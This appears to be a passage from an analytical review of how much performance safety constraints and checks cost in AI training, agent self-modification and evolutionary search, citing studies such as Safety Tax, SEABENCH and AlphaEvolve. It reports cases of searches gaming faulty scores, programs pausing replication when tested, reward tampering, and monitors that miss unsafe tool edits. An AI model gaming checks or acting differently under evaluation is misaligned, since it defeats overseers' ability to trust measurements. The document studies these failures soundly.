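| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72 | 64.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82 | 45.37 |

Anchoring lowered the capability score by 0.14 points in one run and 0.45 in the other. These differences are small compared with the scores, but it would be fairer to compare them with the improvement from training, and the table doesn't include starting scores. If training without anchoring had added 5 points in each run, anchoring would have reduced the gain by about 3% in the first and 9% in the second. The results also don't include the variation between repeated runs, so chance could explain differences of this size.

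The refusal curves suggest how an end-check arm would have performed. Suppose an engineer accepts only models that refuse at least 95% of harmful requests. Free training lowered refusals by 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps, so only versions from early in the run, before most of the training, would pass an end check. With anchoring, the final version would pass too. Any difference between the two arms' scores would again be search loss. Here a constraint during training probably lowers performance less than a check at the end.

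Some details make the result less certain. Liu and colleagues give the weight λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In their test on Llama, a weight of 0.5 raised refusals only to about 90%, so a weight of 0.1 is unlikely to have kept that model above 95%. At high weights, capability fell slightly and the model refused many more harmless requests, up to 18% of them at λ = 0.8. Refusing that many makes an assistant less useful, even if its maths score is unchanged. Liu and colleagues also report the same refusal rate, 69.85%, for two different models after free training, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

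The penalty also measures features instead of refusals. The Llama model still refused almost half of the harmful requests with the circuit switched off, so other features can also produce refusals. A model that relied on those other features might be safe and still incur the penalty, which would be a false-rejection loss. Liu and colleagues prove that refusals change little if the anchored features change little, but they assume that refusals depend mainly on these features, and they don't bound the loss of capability.

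### Adding safety after training

Developers can also train for capability first and safety afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this order on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every refusal followed the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!" In the other, SafeChain, each refusal followed a long and varied chain of thought.

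| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a safety tax. With DirectRefusal, it was 30.91 percentage points, which left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. With SafeChain, it was 7.09 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. The SafeChain figure is less precise than it looks because it averages three tests, one of which has only 30 questions. On that test, the model went from 12 correct answers to 9.

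Most of the 31-point drop in accuracy can't be a loss in the best achievable performance, at least if the engineer may combine two models. If a separate classifier sent harmful requests to the DirectRefusal model and everything else to the original reasoning model, and sorted them perfectly, the pair would reach 63.40% accuracy with 0.8% harmful answers. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the reasoning problems and the system refused them all, accuracy would fall by about 3 points. The rest of the 31-point drop comes from the way this training changed a single set of weights, although a single model of this size may not be able to match the pair exactly.

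The fixed short thought may have taught the model to think too briefly about everything. Training a copy on equally short answers to harmless questions would test this explanation. Some evidence goes against it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy.

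Two other reasoning models show that losing accuracy doesn't reliably make a model safer. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions by only 1 point, but the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points of accuracy, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less damage to DeepSeek32B because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled DeepSeek32B's own reasoning.

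*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice, and notes that methods for reducing it still leave a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the measured drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax could be zero. The second definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a better training method could remove the loss. One such method reverses circuit anchoring by freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest.

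Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They leave open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

### Failures that success did not require

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that edit their own files while the model's weights stay fixed. The agents acted as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of 48 task sequences began with five ordinary tasks, during which the agent could revise its instructions, memory or tools, depending on the sequence. The agent then took five safety tests without making further revisions. A paired agent that never modified itself took the same tests.

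Some changes that helped with one task caused harm in another. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

Das and colleagues designed every safety test so that an agent could complete it without a violation, so the safety requirement should not lower the best possible completion rate. One published test may be an exception. The user asks the agent to tell a friend that she may be late for dinner, and explicitly asks it to include her full insurance numbers and banking details. Including them counts as a privacy failure, so an agent can complete this test safely only if the scoring doesn't require those details.

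To find failures, the researchers used an automated procedure that rewrote each test up to five times, in search of versions that the self-modifying agent failed and the unchanged agent passed. In the final selection, the self-modifying agents had safety failures in 316 of 720 tests and the unchanged agents had none, largely because the procedure selected for tests they passed. Across all the versions tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, but the versions still came from a search for tests that only the self-modifying agents would fail, so neither rate estimates how common failures are in ordinary use.

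In the 720 selected tests, the self-modifying agents completed 340 tasks and the unchanged agents completed 257. A constrained search would count only tasks that an agent completed safely. All 257 of the unchanged agents' completed tasks were safe, so the self-modifying agents would score lower if more than 83 of their 340 involved a violation. Violations occurred in 44% of the self-modifying agents' tests overall. At the same rate among completed tasks, about 190 of the 340 would be safe, and self-modification would have lowered the score. Das and colleagues report completion and safety separately, so the true number of safely completed tasks could be higher or lower.

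### Checking outputs

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and blocks responses that seem likely to cause harm. In a test on one of the models, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. If the wrongly flagged outputs were as likely to complete their tasks as the other safe ones, these false rejections would remove about 10% of the safe successes.

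*LCO* (2026) describes a method closer to population search. A language model generates a small population of candidate outputs, and the method rejects those that break safety constraints. This made the system slightly less helpful, which *LCO* describes as a necessary trade-off. Some of the loss may come from the small population. Three candidates gave the best balance between safety and the amount of computation. If each candidate independently had a 30% chance of breaking a constraint, the method would have nothing to return 30% of the time with one candidate and 2.7% of the time with three. More candidates would reduce this part of the loss further but require more computation.

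Checking outputs can also miss an unsafe change stored elsewhere in the agent. The monitor stopped about 90% of harmful outputs when agents had edited their instructions or memory, but only 55% when they had edited their tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless while the tool it calls contains the fault, so an engineer would also have to test the tool's code before letting the agent reuse it.

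## Case reports from simulators and working systems

The usual comparison between U, the best score from unconstrained search, and B, the best score from constrained search, is valid only if both scores reflect real performance. But a search that tries thousands of candidates may find a fault in the simulator or scoring formula, and a candidate that exploits the fault can outscore every candidate that does the task properly.

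### False scores in simulators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such faults. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected to need many generations, but programs with almost perfect scores appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

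Suppose the unconstrained search scores 100 this way, and a search with a correctly calculated force limit scores 80. The 20-point gap is not a real loss of performance, because the 100-point program would probably wreck the aircraft.

Peter Krcah's simulated jumping creatures show how large such an error can be. In his first experiments, typical creatures jumped about 7 cm, but some scored well just by being tall, so he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as high. They had a heavy head on a long pole and fell over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. A check that rejected falling creatures would have cut the best score by almost 90% without excluding any creature that could jump.

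False scores can also ruin the search itself. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to every candidate, so selection could no longer favour repaired programs over broken ones. A check at the end of the search would remove the candidate that deleted the files but couldn't recover the wasted generations. Banning file deletion during the search would keep the scores informative. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually produced properly repaired programs.

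A high score from an unacceptable candidate can be real. One evolutionary search designed a lens system that outperformed two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 m thick. The optical calculation may have been correct, since the specification had no thickness limit. Adding a limit would lower the true optimum, but that loss wouldn't matter to anyone who needs a lens they can build. An experimenter can often tell a real high score from a false one by watching the winning candidate or scoring it again in a different simulator.

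Some restrictions also hinder a search less than expected. In one experiment, a bug disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm. The arm took five times as long as before to evolve, but it still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around so that the whole robot turned.

### Candidates that behave differently during the check

Safety checks can also have exploitable faults. In another GenProg project, the researchers limited processor time to prevent runaway programs. The search produced programs that slept forever, which met the limit because they used no processor time.

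Charles Ofria worked with small programs that copy themselves and compete inside a computer. He wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

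Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions, but the rates kept rising. Some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test. Ten independent tests would reduce that to about 0.1%, but if a search submitted 10,000 such mutants, about ten would still pass. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

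Faults like these can raise C above S and make the measured loss too small, as with the car that crashes from an untested starting position.

### Safe exploration and reward tampering

Experimenters usually fix a bad score by trial and error, which is risky when the trials use real robots. Lehman identifies three ways to learn what is unsafe: an accurate model that recognises catastrophes, labelled examples of every kind of unsafe situation, or an overseer who blocks dangerous actions during trials. All three need expert knowledge or direct human intervention, so he suspects that safe exploration requires some human oversight.

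He also notes that experiments in evolutionary robotics usually take place in bare simulated rooms where the robot can't damage anything. A check for breakages would reject no candidates there, so it wouldn't lower the score, but it might lower it a lot in a crowded office.

In *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, Nilsen (2021) studied tasks in which a controller can interfere with its own score by changing the scoring rule or falsifying the information the rule receives. Nilsen compared four algorithms on two simulated tasks, one called Rocks and Diamonds and the other about watering tomatoes. NEAT selected for score alone, Novelty Search selected for new behaviour, and MAP-Elites and Novelty Search with Local Competition both combined variety with quality. Nilsen also varied how much human knowledge went into the description of behaviour used to judge variety.

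The algorithms that looked for varied behaviour were better at finding and keeping safe solutions. Human knowledge improved the reliability and quality of safe solutions, but the algorithms could avoid tampering without it. The opportunity to tamper could also stop a search from learning the intended task, so a check that rejected tampering might raise real performance while lowering the recorded score. Nilsen compared kinds of search, so the comparison can't show how large either effect would be.

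### AlphaEvolve's checks

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search for computer programs, built by Google DeepMind. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The company announced the system in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and gave details in a white paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*. The two documents describe these checks and gains:

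| Proposal | Check | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for assigning jobs to computers | Ranks only computers that can run the job; tested on workloads not used in the search | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications | Leaves the arithmetic unchanged; tested on input sizes not used in the search | 23% faster on average |
| Code for the attention step in a language model | Output compared with the original's on random inputs; experts confirmed the final version | 32% faster |
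| Arithmetic circuit for an AI chip | Verification that the circuit still does the same job; chip designers confirmed the change | No figure given |

The job formula scores each computer as

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the computer's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A computer with 4 free processors and 16 GB has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 8 free processors and 10 GB has c = 0.25 and m = 0.8, and scores about −4.6. The formula prefers the first computer. Using the second would leave six processors free but only 2 GB of memory, so most of those processors might sit idle.

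Google's scheduler removes computers that lack room for a job before it applies a formula, so the safety requirement doesn't reject any formulas. A completely different scheduler, such as one that also moved running jobs, might recover more capacity, but this search could not have found it. By May 2025 the formula it found had been in use for over a year, and measurements across Google's computers had confirmed the simulated gain.

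Google also reports that the formula outperformed a deep reinforcement learning approach and was easier to read and debug. Requiring readable code therefore didn't lower performance relative to that alternative, although the white paper gives no figures for the comparison.

For the two speed-ups, an unchecked search would be a meaningless baseline, because a program that returns zeros without multiplying anything is faster than any correct one. GenProg once similarly "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it counted as sorted. If an unchecked search returned such a program, the gap between U and B would measure only how much faster it is to skip the work.

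The circuit is weaker evidence of a useful gain. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, but the white paper reports that the software used later in chip design found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. In an update (Google DeepMind, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says its next-generation chips include a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit from AlphaEvolve, but he gives no figure for the gain. The update also reports a 20% reduction in write amplification, the amount of data written to storage relative to the amount in the original request, in Google's Spanner database.

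According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, top-ranked programs return to AlphaEvolve's database. Because incorrect programs are rejected during the search, gaps between correct programs could block the search. A language model can rewrite many lines at once, so it may cross such gaps more easily than an algorithm that makes small random changes. Running AlphaEvolve with nearly correct programs kept in the database would test whether these gaps limit the search.

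Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026. *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that customers define how to score candidate programs, so the reliability of the results depends partly on their scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

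### A safety test before each change

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, put a simulated safety test between a language model and a factory machine. Roll-to-roll machines pass a continuous sheet of material over driven rollers, and the wrong tension can wrinkle or damage the sheet. The language model examines how the machine responds and proposes new controller settings. The machine receives them only if they meet three conditions in simulation:

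- The motor commands, and the speed at which they change, stay within fixed limits.
- Overall performance is better than with the current settings.
- The worst error stays within a tolerance when the machine's physical properties vary within a set range.

The table shows the typical tension error, in newtons (N), for two tests. The comparison controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the machine.

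| Controller | Tension target changes | Sheet speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial settings | 2.36 N | 1.67 N |
| After one approved change | 1.43 N | 0.79 N |
| After two | 1.04 N | 0.45 N |
| After three | – | 0.29 N |
| Model predictive control | 1.62 N | 1.01 N |

The approved changes reduced the error by 56% in the first test and 82% in the second, so the safety test still allowed large improvements. But Li and colleagues didn't run a version without the safety test or report how many proposals it rejected. It may have rejected better settings.

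The "real" machine in these tests was a second simulation with different properties, although the abstract mentions a "lab-scale" system. Its friction coefficient, for example, was 15, while the safety test used 10. Li and colleagues leave trials on physical equipment to future work. Such trials matter because a controller can pass a simulated check and still fail in reality, as happened with the verified quadrotor controllers that crashed.

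The second condition isn't a safety requirement, and it could cause search loss. It combines tension error in newtons, overshoot in percent and settling time in seconds by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Overshoot dominates the result because its numbers are larger. An error of 0.38, an overshoot of 16.3 and a settling time of 1.62 give 16.4. A proposal that halves the error but raises the overshoot to 16.8 gets 16.9, so the filter rejects it as worse.

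Even with better weights, a rule that every change must improve performance would block any route that temporarily makes performance worse. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which self-copying programs evolved the ability to compare two numbers. Some successful lines of descent included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half. The rule would have ended those lines.

### Missing comparisons and unpublished failures

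AlphaEvolve's deployed programs are good evidence that valuable candidates can pass a check, but measuring how much the check lowered performance also requires the best score achievable without it. The job-scheduling formula recovers 0.7% of Google's capacity. Google's measurements are compatible with a best possible scheduler that would recover 0.8%, which would make the shortfall small, or one that would recover 3%, in which case the formula misses more than three quarters of the possible gain.

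Published cases are also a selected sample. Google has a commercial reason to publicise its successes, and a company whose check rejected every useful program would have little reason to publicise that. Lehman and colleagues selected in the opposite direction, choosing their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising. Neither set of cases shows how often checks preserve good candidates or how often searches exploit faults.

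Selection affects ordinary research papers too. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix faulty scores and report only the final, successful experiments. A published "free" search may therefore already exclude several kinds of cheating, which would make its U more trustworthy than the score from a first attempt. But readers can't tell which candidates the researchers ruled out or how much this changed the score.
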